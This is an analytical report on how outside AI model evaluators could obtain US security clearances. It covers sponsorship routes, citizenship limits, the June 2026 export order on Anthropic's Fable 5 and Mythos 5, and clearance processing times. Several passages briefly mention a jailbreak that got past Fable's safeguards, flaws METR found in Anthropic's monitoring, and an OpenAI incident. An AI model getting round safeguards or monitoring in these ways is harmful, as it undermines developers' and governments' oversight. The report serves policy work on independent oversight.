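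Personnel exchanges suit longer projects. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The borrowed employee can stay on their home institution's payroll. A university professor would qualify easily, but a nonprofit evaluator might not. The law covers nonprofits whose principal functions include offering research or advice to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. An evaluator that mostly tests models for developers would have to persuade an agency that its government work also counts as a principal function.

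The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a clearance programme for people in private companies who need classified warnings about threats to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The U.S. Code's *Title 6, §662* opens it to infrastructure owners and operators, representatives of industry councils and information-sharing groups, and others the secretary of homeland security selects. DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure* describes a process in which a federal official nominates someone for a Secret clearance and helps them complete the request. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, had taken over the programme by the time it published *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022). Under a related arrangement for sharing classified information with infrastructure companies, DHS takes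 on duties similar to those of a company's security officer.

That arrangement would relieve a small nonprofit of much of the burden, but an AI evaluator does not fit the programme well. METR does not run a power grid or represent the companies that do. The secretary could select others, perhaps on the grounds that evaluators need to know how foreign hackers use AI. Even then, the programme is designed to tell people about threats to infrastructure, and a Secret clearance from it would not entitle METR to see the NSA's test.

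Every route requires an official who wants that particular reviewer. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also attacked people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long been concerned about AI. One of the lead investigators of the July incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers.

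It is fair to ask about such ties whether or not a reviewer needs a clearance. But an agency that dislikes an evaluator can decline to sponsor them without proving a conflict of interest. A defence contractor that already has a facility clearance and a friendly relationship with the agency would have a large advantage, even if it knew less about how AI agents misbehave.

### JASON and its sponsors

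The US government has long used cleared outsiders for technical advice. One of the most independent groups is JASON, whose members are mostly academic scientists. Since 1960 they have spent part of each summer studying problems for defence and intelligence agencies, often with classified information. The group chooses its own members, which protects it from agencies that want agreeable advisers. A 2017 JASON report examined AI research for the Defense Department.

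JASON shows that a person can have a clearance and still give officials unwelcome advice. But the group needs an agency to pay for its studies and give it access to information, and sponsors have twice used their power over it. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, withdrew its support after JASON rejected new members DARPA had proposed. Another Pentagon office took over the contract.

In March 2019 the Defense Department ended that contract too. It told MITRE, the nonprofit that managed JASON's work, to wind up operations by the end of April. The department said its needs had changed and the decision made economic sense, but members of Congress and scientists objected to losing an independent source of advice. The National Nuclear Security Administration soon provided a temporary contract, and in December Congress directed the defense secretary to seek JASON's help again.

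The members had lost the customer that gave them a reason to see classified information. They had not failed any security check, and their expertise had not changed between March and May. A similar group of AI reviewers would be safer with several sponsors, or with a law that made it hard for one agency to end the arrangement. It would also need more of its members' time. A summer study might be long enough to review one safeguard, but not to carry out an assessment like Apollo Research's current one at OpenAI.

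### Research centres as assessors

Federally funded research and development centres are a more permanent source of cleared expertise. Universities, nonprofits or companies run them, and a federal agency sponsors each one and supplies most of its work. The centres can see government and business information that ordinary contractors cannot. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private firms for federal contracts. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings, so an agency could give them an AI assessment without first having to clear a new organisation.

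Their clearance requirements vary with the work. MITRE, which runs several such centres, has advertised an AI security job that involves finding weaknesses in national security systems. Applicants do not need a clearance, but anyone hired must have a TS/SCI clearance with a polygraph within a year, so only US citizens can apply.

RAND, a research organisation that runs federally funded centres, has advertised posts for scientists to test AI models, with a focus on biological risks. The job site lists the posts under Secret clearances, but RAND's own text describes the ability to get a clearance, including US citizenship, as "preferred but not required". So even an organisation that does a lot of classified work can employ uncleared people to evaluate AI. The posts initially last one year, so a new employee could spend much of the term waiting for a clearance if RAND required one.

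In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed using these centres as assessors under Executive Order 14409 and named four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. They would act as intermediaries between the developers and the agencies, and the agencies would still make the final decision about each model. The federation accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have the necessary contracts, facilities and staff.

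The centres do not depend on developers for money because their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. They could also compare a company's results with the government's classified ones, which METR cannot do. If a developer claimed that its model was poor at hacking and the NSA's test showed otherwise, a centre could examine both sets of results to investigate the disagreement.

The objection is that the centres depend on the agencies whose judgment they would be checking. Their existing relationships with those agencies are a practical advantage, as the federation says, but the NSA, whose test they would be checking, also sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on the federation's list. A scientist there who thought the test was badly designed would have to tell the centre's main customer. They might well do so, since honest technical criticism is part of what sponsors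 pay for, but outsiders who could not read the criticism would have no way to know whether it had been made.

A different sponsor would reduce this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded centre under the Commerce Department to develop ways to measure and evaluate AI models. The centre would not depend on the NSA for most of its work, so it could criticise the NSA's test more freely. It would be in a weaker position to criticise CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department.

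Another of the federation's proposals, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), would keep auditors in the private sector. It recommends a federal clearinghouse, funded by voluntary company fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. The proposal mainly aims to stop developers from picking their own auditors, but it could also help with sponsorship, because an auditor working for a federal body would have a government client. If an audit required classified information, that body could request clearances for the few people who needed them, while the rest of the team worked under ordinary contracts.

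## Citizenship rules and the supply of machine-learning experts

Executive Order 12968 normally limits security clearances to US citizens, so permanent residents (green card holders) are ineligible even if an agency wants to sponsor them, however long they have lived in the country. For example, a researcher who came from India in 2014 for a doctorate and now leads an evaluation team in California might be ineligible until well into the 2030s. Limits on green cards per country have created queues of a decade or more for skilled Indian workers, and most people must then hold the card for five years before applying for citizenship.

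### Limited access for non-citizens

The order's one exception lets an agency with compelling mission-related reasons give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project. The person may see only what the US government could release to their country of citizenship, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of their life.

Non-U.S. citizens who work for contractors can receive a Limited Access Authorization, which DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* distinguishes from a clearance. It ends with the project. Before applying, the employer needs either a written government decision that it may disclose the information to that person or an export licence from the State Department. The government official responsible for the contract must endorse the request. The authorization goes no higher than Secret,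 but the applicant must go through a Tier 5 investigation, the kind used for Top Secret clearances. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, such authorizations are rare, and the government must generally show that nobody who already has a clearance is available.

A British evaluator who has lived in San Francisco since 2015 might qualify, because the US shares many secrets with the UK and investigators could check her record. A Chinese evaluator who arrived in 2021 almost certainly would not. The US releases very little classified information to China, and American investigators cannot freely interview his former neighbours in Wuhan.

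Even the British evaluator could not do the AI reviews that most need classified access, because the contractors' manual excludes intelligence information and Restricted Data from these authorizations. She could not do the classified part of a review of Anthropic's nuclear classifier, and she probably could not see the NSA's hacking test if the agency treats it as intelligence.

### Relatives, contacts and second passports

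Naturalised citizens are eligible on the same terms as people born in the US, and the order prohibits discrimination by national origin. But their applications often raise more questions. Under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which has set out the 13 adjudicative guidelines since 2017, adjudicators must consider whether another government could pressure the applicant through a foreign relative, friend or colleague. The answer depends on the country, the foreign contact's job, the closeness of the relationship and the strength of the applicant's ties to the US.

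An applicant with retired parents in Toronto will rarely have a problem, but one with a brother who works at a Chinese military university could easily be refused a clearance. This can happen even if nobody doubts the applicant's own loyalty, because the order requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

Professional contacts matter too, because the questionnaire asks about close or continuing contact with foreign nationals over the past seven years, and many AI researchers have written papers with people in other countries. A paid post at a Chinese university would lead to much harder questions than meeting someone at a conference, which is easy to explain.

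Under the 2017 guidelines, dual citizenship does not in itself disqualify an applicant. Applicants must disclose a foreign passport, and hiding one would be a more serious problem than having it. They must also use their American passport to enter and leave the US.

### Where AI researchers come from

Nobody publishes the citizenship of AI evaluators. The best-known figures on AI researchers come from studies of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and most of these figures measure where people studied. In 2019, the think tank MacroPolo used the country where an author did their undergraduate degree as a first guess at their country of origin, and later studies copied the method.

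Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) revisits a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Among those who then worked at US institutions, 31% had a first degree from the US, 27% from China, and 11% each from India and Europe. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that the Chinese share had risen to 38% by the 2022 conference. The Economist randomly sampled 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference. About 35% of the authors at US institutions had a first degree from China, and about as many had one from the US.

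Conference authors may not resemble the people who build or test frontier models, since the leading companies publish less than universities. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. But the list included marketing and design staff, so the 15% figure does not show that OpenAI's researchers are less international than conference authors.

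Other studies count people born abroad. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found in 2019 that 59% of employed computer scientists with doctorates in the US were born in other countries, Hu reported in the South China Morning Post. That figure includes people who became citizens decades ago and can get clearances like any other citizen.

The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earn nearly half of AI-related doctorates in the US. This is the closest measure to the clearance rule, but it records citizenship at graduation, and some of these graduates will later naturalise.

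The choice of measure can greatly change the estimate of how many researchers a clearance rule would exclude. Suppose that 35 of 100 researchers at US institutions have American first degrees, as in The Economist's sample. If 32 of those 35 are citizens, and so are 23 of the other 65, mostly through naturalisation, then the rule would exclude 45 of the 100, although 65 have foreign first degrees. The 32 and 23 are guesses, chosen so that the total share of citizens, 55%, is slightly above the White House's figure for new graduates.

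### How many evaluators would be left

This rough calculation shows how citizenship combines with the other limits on clearances. It starts with 200 people in the US who are good enough to evaluate frontier models. The last column shows how the final total would change if one share varied within a plausible range and the others stayed the same.

| Step | Share who pass | People left | Basis | Final total if this share varied |
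|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified evaluators | – | 200 | Assumed | – |
| Are US citizens | 55% | 110 | Estimated from measured data on graduates | 7 to 13 (at 40% to 70%) |
| Are willing to accept vetting and its restrictions | 50% | 55 | Assumed | 5 to 15 (at 25% to 75%) |
| Find a sponsor | 20% | 11 | Assumed | 2 to 25 (at 5% to 50%) |
| Receive approval | 90% | 10 | Assumed | 9 to 11 (at 80% to 97%) |

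On these numbers, sponsorship matters most. If agencies sponsored every willing citizen, the final total would rise from 10 to about 50, while opening clearances to non-citizens on equal terms would raise it only to 18. Citizenship would matter more only if agencies already sponsored more than 55% of willing citizens, and no agency currently has instructions to sponsor outside reviewers.

The calculation understates the citizenship rule's effect on a particular team because it treats evaluators as interchangeable. Three people investigated OpenAI's July incident. A team of three picked from this pool for skill alone would have about a one in six chance (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55) of being all citizens. Otherwise, the team would have to replace someone or split the work so that only citizens saw the classified part.

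### The order of June 12, 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried excluding people by nationality from two unclassified AI models. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

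The administration was already worried about who could use Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* reported that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation had access to it. According to the White House, the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn access without needing the threat. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary that people could jailbreak the new models, or get round their safeguards.

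Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the evening of Friday, June 12. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or releasing it to any "foreign person", with civil and criminal penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

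The order applied inside the US because of the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the US as an export to that person's home country. As an example of the penalties for similar conduct, *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (lifearchitect, 2026) cites the case of J. Reece Roth, a professor who went to prison for four years for letting foreign students see Air Force research.

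Export rules and clearance rules exclude different people. In the export regulations, "foreign person" does not include permanent residents or people with refugee status or asylum. Under that definition, a green-card holder at Anthropic could have kept using Mythos despite being unable to get a clearance. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the directive as covering all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees.

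The order was aimed at foreigners, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

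### The partial authorisation and the withdrawal

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that a June 26 letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed US companies and agencies. The letter also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had assessed the risk of diversion and concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place.

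Within two weeks, access to Mythos had come to depend on a person's employer instead of their nationality. The published wording does not distinguish between foreign employees by country, so a Chinese citizen at a listed company could apparently use Mythos 5. An American at an unlisted nonprofit still could not, because Anthropic had restored access only for the approved organisations. The letter did not authorise Fable 5 for anyone.

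Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Withdrawing the order left unresolved whether the department had the power to issue it.

A review team could also break such an order through its software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a deemed export could occur if a company's systems automatically send a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model. A team that used a controlled model to analyse evidence would have to check the nationality of everyone whose requests reached the model.

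### What happened to outside evaluators

Outside evaluators had done much of their work before the order. Before launch, the UK's AISI, several private organisations, the US government and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group, published its evaluation of both models on the day they went offline. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Evaluates Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called that evaluation the most complete public record of the models' capabilities.

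After June 12, evaluators who relied on ordinary accounts lost access along with everyone else, whatever their nationality. Neither Anthropic nor the government announced an exemption for safety testing, and press reports on the June 26 list do not mention METR or any other private evaluator. Some evaluators may have kept access by private arrangement. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that expert safety researchers were continuing to attack Fable's safeguards, but did not say whether they were employees or outsiders. Government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

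The shutdown came when independent testing would have been most useful, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about a technical question. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the software flaws that Fable had identified in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic was right, the jailbreak gave hackers only what they could get from other products. An outside team with access to Fable and a copy of the report could have checked this, perhaps in a few days. Instead, the public had to rely on Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and the government, which was defending its order.

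### The case for nationality limits

The best argument for nationality limits is that a foreign government can put pressure on even a loyal reviewer, for example by threatening the reviewer's parents. A 2017 Chinese law requires the country's citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. China also recruits researchers openly. The Economist reports that schemes such as the Qiming Plan offer them more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, plus generous grants and help with housing. A reviewer who had spent a month looking for weaknesses in a developer's monitoring would be a valuable recruit.

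Checking an applicant's background is also a practical problem. Investigators can talk to a landlord in Boston but can't usefully talk to one in Beijing. Most naturalised citizens have spent at least five years in the US, so they have a record there that investigators can examine.

Citizenship is a poor guide to whether a foreign government could coerce an expert. Threats against parents in Shanghai work just as well on a naturalised American as on a Chinese citizen, and the adjudicative guidelines assess that risk person by person. A flat ban on foreigners also excludes Canadians and Danes, whose governments are unlikely to make such threats. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the June order "cartoonish" for keeping Britain from using the best American models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

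Nationality limits on reviewers also achieve less if the developer employs foreign nationals. If a Chinese engineer helped build a monitoring system, a Chinese citizen already knows how it works, even if Chinese reviewers are barred from examining it. A reviewer would still add some risk, as any extra person does, and might carry one company's secrets to another. But the June 26 letter let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again without singling out any country, so the government evidently thought the company could manage the risk from its own foreign staff.

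### The cost in expertise

The data support the claim that nationality limits exclude a large share of a small pool of experts. Critics go further and argue that the limits exclude the people most able to find faults, but no study has compared how many faults citizens and non-citizens find. Still, a shortage of one rare skill can matter more than the total number of reviewers. A single METR staff member found the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in March. If a citizenship rule had excluded that person, another reviewer might have missed them.

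Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned in June that the order would probably convince many Chinese-born researchers at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China. Evidence from before the order is mixed. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in their sample who worked in the US in 2019 were still there in 2025, despite years of visa trouble and suspicion. But The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% by 2025.

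Researchers can also move to another company in the same country. Yao Shunyu moved from Anthropic to Google in 2025, partly because he objected to what Anthropic's executives had said about China, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). A developer that banned Chinese reviewers might lose some of its Chinese staff in the same way.

### Proposals to widen the pool

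The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, recommended changes to both clearances and immigration in its 2021 final report. It urged the government to reform clearances at Top Secret and above, and to make intelligence agencies accept one another's clearance decisions. A programme called Trusted Workforce 2.0 was already reforming the government's vetting of all applicants, but it did not change the citizenship rule.

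The commission also wanted to give green cards to foreigners who earn doctorates in science and technology at American universities. This would have done more to widen the pool, because a green card starts the five-year wait for citizenship. In 2022 the House of Representatives passed a similar measure to exempt such graduates from the annual limits on green cards, but Congress dropped it from the final CHIPS and Science Act.

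People who make an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence work can become citizens after one year of residence, but immigration law limits this shortcut to five people a year.

In a much larger programme that began in 2008, the military recruited more than 10,000 non-citizens with medical or language skills and offered them rapid citizenship in return for service. The Pentagon stopped recruiting through the programme in 2016 because of security concerns and imposed stricter background checks on those it had already signed up. Many then waited years for the checks to finish.

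## How long a clearance takes compared with a model release

Even an American with a willing sponsor usually waits more than six months for a clearance. ClearanceJobs reports the latest DCSA averages for people in industry, which a DCSA official presented to a committee of officials and contractors on ExecutiveGov's date of September 2, 2026:

| Stage | What happens | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
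| Initiation | Staff check the application and open the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | Investigators check records and conduct interviews | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | Officials decide whether the person is eligible | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | | 243 days | 197 days |

These totals leave out the time spent finding a sponsor. They also seem to leave out the time an applicant spends on the questionnaire, since ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) indicate that timing starts after the applicant submits it.

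### Why the official figures disagree

In 2004 Congress set a goal of deciding at least 90% of clearance applications within an average of 60 days, with 40 for the investigation and 20 for adjudication. Agencies have since tended to report the average for their fastest 90% of cases, which leaves out the longest delays. If nine people wait 200 days each and a tenth person waits 630, the average for the fastest 90% is 200 days, but the average for all ten is 243.

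DCSA's September figures cover all cases, so comparing them with earlier reports doesn't show whether waits have grown. On the old measure, Top Secret clearances in industry took 249 days in July to September 2024 and 227 days in the last quarter of 2025. Secret clearances went from 138 days to 156 over the same period. The 2024 figures come from Kyzer, who writes for ClearanceJobs, and the 2025 figures from ClearanceJobs.

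Government-wide figures cover federal employees as well as contractors. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took an average of 220 days in July to September 2025. Investigation took 168 of those days and adjudication took 40, the reverse of the recent pattern in industry. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council revised its figure for Secret clearances in one quarter from 104 days to 92 between two reports, without explanation.

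In *Personnel Vetting*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Czyz (2026) said that agencies averaged 206 days on the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, doubts the underlying data, and Czyz testified that over 60% of the oversight data it had reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete. Even if that average were 20% too high, agencies would still have missed the goal by about 50 days.

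### From one queue to another

DCSA cut its government-wide backlog of investigations by 56% during 2025, to about 117,000 cases. But finished investigations then piled up awaiting adjudication. Between late 2024 and February 2026, the number of industry cases awaiting investigation fell from 35,000 to 13,500, while the number awaiting adjudication rose from 2,000 to 12,200. The two queues combined shrank by only about 30%.

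In early 2024, adjudication averaged 20 days for cases that avoided a computer fault, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2024). Some of the increase to 126 days may come from the new way of counting. Clearing a backlog also raises the average temporarily, because the figures count old cases when officials close them. Someone who applies today might therefore wait less than 243 days.

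Demand is rising again, however, and AI reviewers would join the same queue as other applicants. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* put the number of pending investigations at 98,000 in January 2026 and more than 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. The council attributes the increase to requests from the military and other agencies, as well as follow-up work on people who already have clearances.

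Few applicants are refused a clearance after waiting for one. The director of the Pentagon office that hears contractors' clearance cases told the advisory committee's March meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably.

### What shortens the wait

An interim clearance lets someone see some classified information before the investigation ends. DCSA routinely considers contractors' applicants for one after checking their questionnaire, fingerprints, citizenship and other records. But an interim Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data, so its holder could not compare Anthropic's nuclear classifier with that data. Officials are also less likely to grant an interim clearance if the questionnaire raises unresolved concerns, such as close relatives in China.

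Agencies make similar early decisions, called preliminary determinations, to let new staff start work. The Performance Accountability Council counted more than 144,000 favourable ones at 13 agencies in 2025 and estimated that they saved an average of 132 days each. For high-risk jobs, these decisions took about 28 days at the end of that year. New staff who start this way cannot necessarily see classified material. They can spend their first months on unclassified tasks, but that would be little use to a reviewer whose job was to compare a developer's results with the NSA's.

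People who already have a clearance can be cleared much faster. The Defense Department takes about two days to accept an existing clearance when someone moves within the department to a job at the same or a lower level. For jobs at intelligence agencies, however, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* warns applicants that an existing clearance may not speed things up.

Continuous vetting spares cleared people a full reinvestigation every five years or so, but it does not speed up a first clearance. It can also cause delays. According to ExecutiveGov, a contractors' representative complained at the September meeting that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new programmes. Contractors have no reliable timetable for resolving these alerts, so a cleared reviewer could be unavailable for a new assignment despite having done nothing wrong.

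Automation helps most with simple cases. In 2025, agencies used software to make more than 102,000 favourable adjudications, which the council estimates saved about 41 days each. DCSA says AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026). An official there described using AI for very small decisions that then go to a human. The agency made this claim in June, so its latest averages would show little of any recent improvement. Faster checks would not shorten the whole process to hours unless adjudication sped up too.

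### What lengthens it

A contractor's employee who needs access to intelligence material (SCI) must also go through a separate nomination and briefing. Industry representatives have complained for more than a year about how slowly the military handles these steps. An Air Force pilot scheme cut the time by 60% to 80%, so much of the delay seems avoidable. Applicants for jobs at intelligence agencies wait 9 to 12 months on average, and some must take a polygraph or a psychological examination.

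Foreign ties can also slow a case, because investigators have more people and places to check and the software that adjudicates simple cases is less likely to handle it. Many AI researchers have such ties, so they probably wait longer than the average applicant.

Paperwork errors and politics can delay a clearance regardless of the applicant's background. Investigators send back about 4% of applications because of missing fingerprints, incomplete answers and similar mistakes, and fixing these can take weeks. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, DCSA's *NISP Notification* told contractors that an agency had to confirm that new clearance requests supported work allowed to continue, and an AI review might not have qualified.

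Urgency can do little to shorten the wait for a clearance, as the experience of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, shows. CISA lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration, and in June 2026 the homeland security secretary promised to refill about 600 jobs. On September 9, its acting director said that about 250 people whom CISA had already screened and hired were still waiting for clearances (Smalley 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). The same day, he warned of potentially devastating cyberattacks. Unlike these recruits, an outside reviewer would begin without a sponsor, a job or a boss who badly wanted them to start.

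### A clearance during a 30-day review

Suppose a developer offers the government a model on January 4, 2027, for a 30-day review under Executive Order 14409, and an agency nominates an outside reviewer that day. The review ends on February 3. At the latest average processing times, the reviewer would get a Secret clearance on July 20 or a Top Secret clearance on September 4, seven months after the review ends.

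Clearances would still be too slow for model releases if the government met its official goals. A 2019 law set a goal of deciding 90% of Top Secret cases within 90 days by the end of 2021, and the government's current reform programme has a target of 75 days for high-risk cases.

| Speed of the decision | Days | When it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Latest average for Top Secret in industry | 243 | 213 days after the review ends |
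| Latest average for Secret in industry | 197 | 167 days after |
| Top Secret goal in GAO's testimony | 114 | 84 days after |
| Top Secret objective in the 2019 law | 90 | 60 days after |
| Current target for high-risk cases | 75 | 45 days after |
| Preliminary determination for a high-risk job, late 2025 | 28 | 2 days before |

Only the preliminary determination arrives in time, and it leaves two days for the work. The government is also still some way from meeting the 75-day target. Czyz notes that it has postponed completing its vetting reforms from 2026 to 2028, partly because of repeated delays to a new computer system.

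Developers often replace their models faster than agencies grant clearances. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, and GPT-5.2 29 days later. Anthropic took 111 days to get from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, less than half the average wait of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance. If an agency had nominated a reviewer on the day GPT-5.2 came out, an average wait would have ended on August 11, 2026, after METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

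A clearance that came after a model's release would still have some value, because the model might remain in use and the reviewer could examine its successors. But if the government wanted reviewers to see classified evidence before a release, it would have to clear them in advance rather than choose them when the model arrived.

### How large a standing pool would need to be

The size of such a pool depends mainly on how many reviews happen at once. If the government reviewed 12 models a year for 30 days each, with four outside reviewers per model, an average of about one review would be under way at any time. If the start dates were random, two or more reviews would overlap about a quarter of the time, and four or more about 2% of the time.

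Release dates can cluster because developers compete. In November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released major models within 12 days. It would therefore be sensible to plan for three reviews at once, which would take 12 people. If only half of the pool were free at short notice, and a quarter of those had a conflict of interest with the developer, the pool would need 32 members.

A pool of 32 is large for this field. On the earlier estimate, only about 50 qualified evaluators would have clearances even if agencies sponsored every willing citizen, so agencies would have to sponsor about two-thirds of those willing to fill the pool. On the same assumptions, a pool of eight could supply three reviewers for one model at a time, but it would be too small whenever two reviews overlapped.

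The larger pool would also need regular replacements. If 15% of its members left each year, the sponsor would have to find about five new people a year and nominate each at least eight months before needing them. At the rate the Performance Accountability Council reports for continuous vetting, 32 members would generate one or two new alerts a year that required action. This is a small burden, but an alert could remove the pool's only specialist in a subject for months.

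Secure facilities could take longer to approve than people. Contractors told the March meeting that facility accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months because of a backlog at a single organisation. If a new evaluator wanted its own room for intelligence material instead of using a government site, its staff might be cleared well before the room was accredited.

The clearances would be harder to justify because of the rules against excess clearances. Twelve reviews with four people each would take about 1,000 working days a year, or roughly six weeks per pool member. An agency would have to explain why it needed 32 cleared people for work that five full-time employees could do. Its best argument would be that releases come in clusters and five employees could not cover three reviews at once.

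The sponsor would also have to choose the pool's members before it knew what they would be reviewing. If an incident in August involved an unusual flaw in a developer's chips, a pool assembled in January might include nobody who understood it. An uncleared chip specialist could start reviewing the developer's own records once both sides signed a contract. But a pool member would have to compare the specialist's findings with any classified evidence, and might not understand the chips well enough to know what to look for.

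## Clearances held by staff of government AI institutes

A government can avoid the wait for clearances by recruiting people who already have them. CAISI tried this when it advertised for a specialist in offensive hacking. The advert came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Applicants needed a current TS/SCI clearance because the job required "immediate access to classified intelligence".

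That condition limited applicants mostly to people from intelligence agencies, the military and their contractors. Applicants also needed at least a year of advanced experience in work such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. NIST was recruiting under a special authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, and the clearance requirement made the shortage worse. Even a highly skilled university hacker could not apply without a clearance, including one willing to wait eight months to get it.

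### CAISI's uncleared posts

CAISI does not ask for a clearance in every job. NIST mentions none in another advert, for a research scientist to study how AI systems perform in businesses and government agencies. The scientist would write research papers and blog posts and develop tools for anyone to use, whereas the hacking specialist would brief senior officials on risks. CAISI therefore seems to divide its work by whether a job draws on intelligence, with uncleared staff producing most of what the public can read.

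Jobs that don't require a clearance are still closed to many AI researchers. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice for a similar research post, required US citizenship, so a green-card holder would be ineligible even though the job involved no classified information. CAISI has also offered less formal ways to take part, including guest research and collaborations with nonprofits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

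Both the hacking specialist and the research scientist must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that. The disclosure checks for conflicts of interest, such as shares in a developer, so it addresses independence more directly than a clearance does. An agency could ask an outside reviewer for the same disclosure without involving the clearance system.

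### What classified knowledge adds to a test

Public tests can measure a model's general hacking ability, but intelligence can show which skills matter most. For example, an intelligence agency might learn that foreign hackers have broken into a water company's network but cannot work out how to control the pumps. A cleared specialist could then design a test of whether a model would help with that step, while an uncleared tester, without that information, might measure something the hackers can already do.

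The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* makes a similar case for government testing. It explains that working out how a model could contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about methods and attackers. Government experts can also use classified knowledge to write questions, as they did when they tested Claude on nuclear weapons.

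Tests of this kind must be run in a secure place. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Government testers can then ask a model classified questions without exposing the questions on the developer's systems. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, because if a model refused to answer, testers couldn't see what it could do for someone who had found a way around its safeguards.

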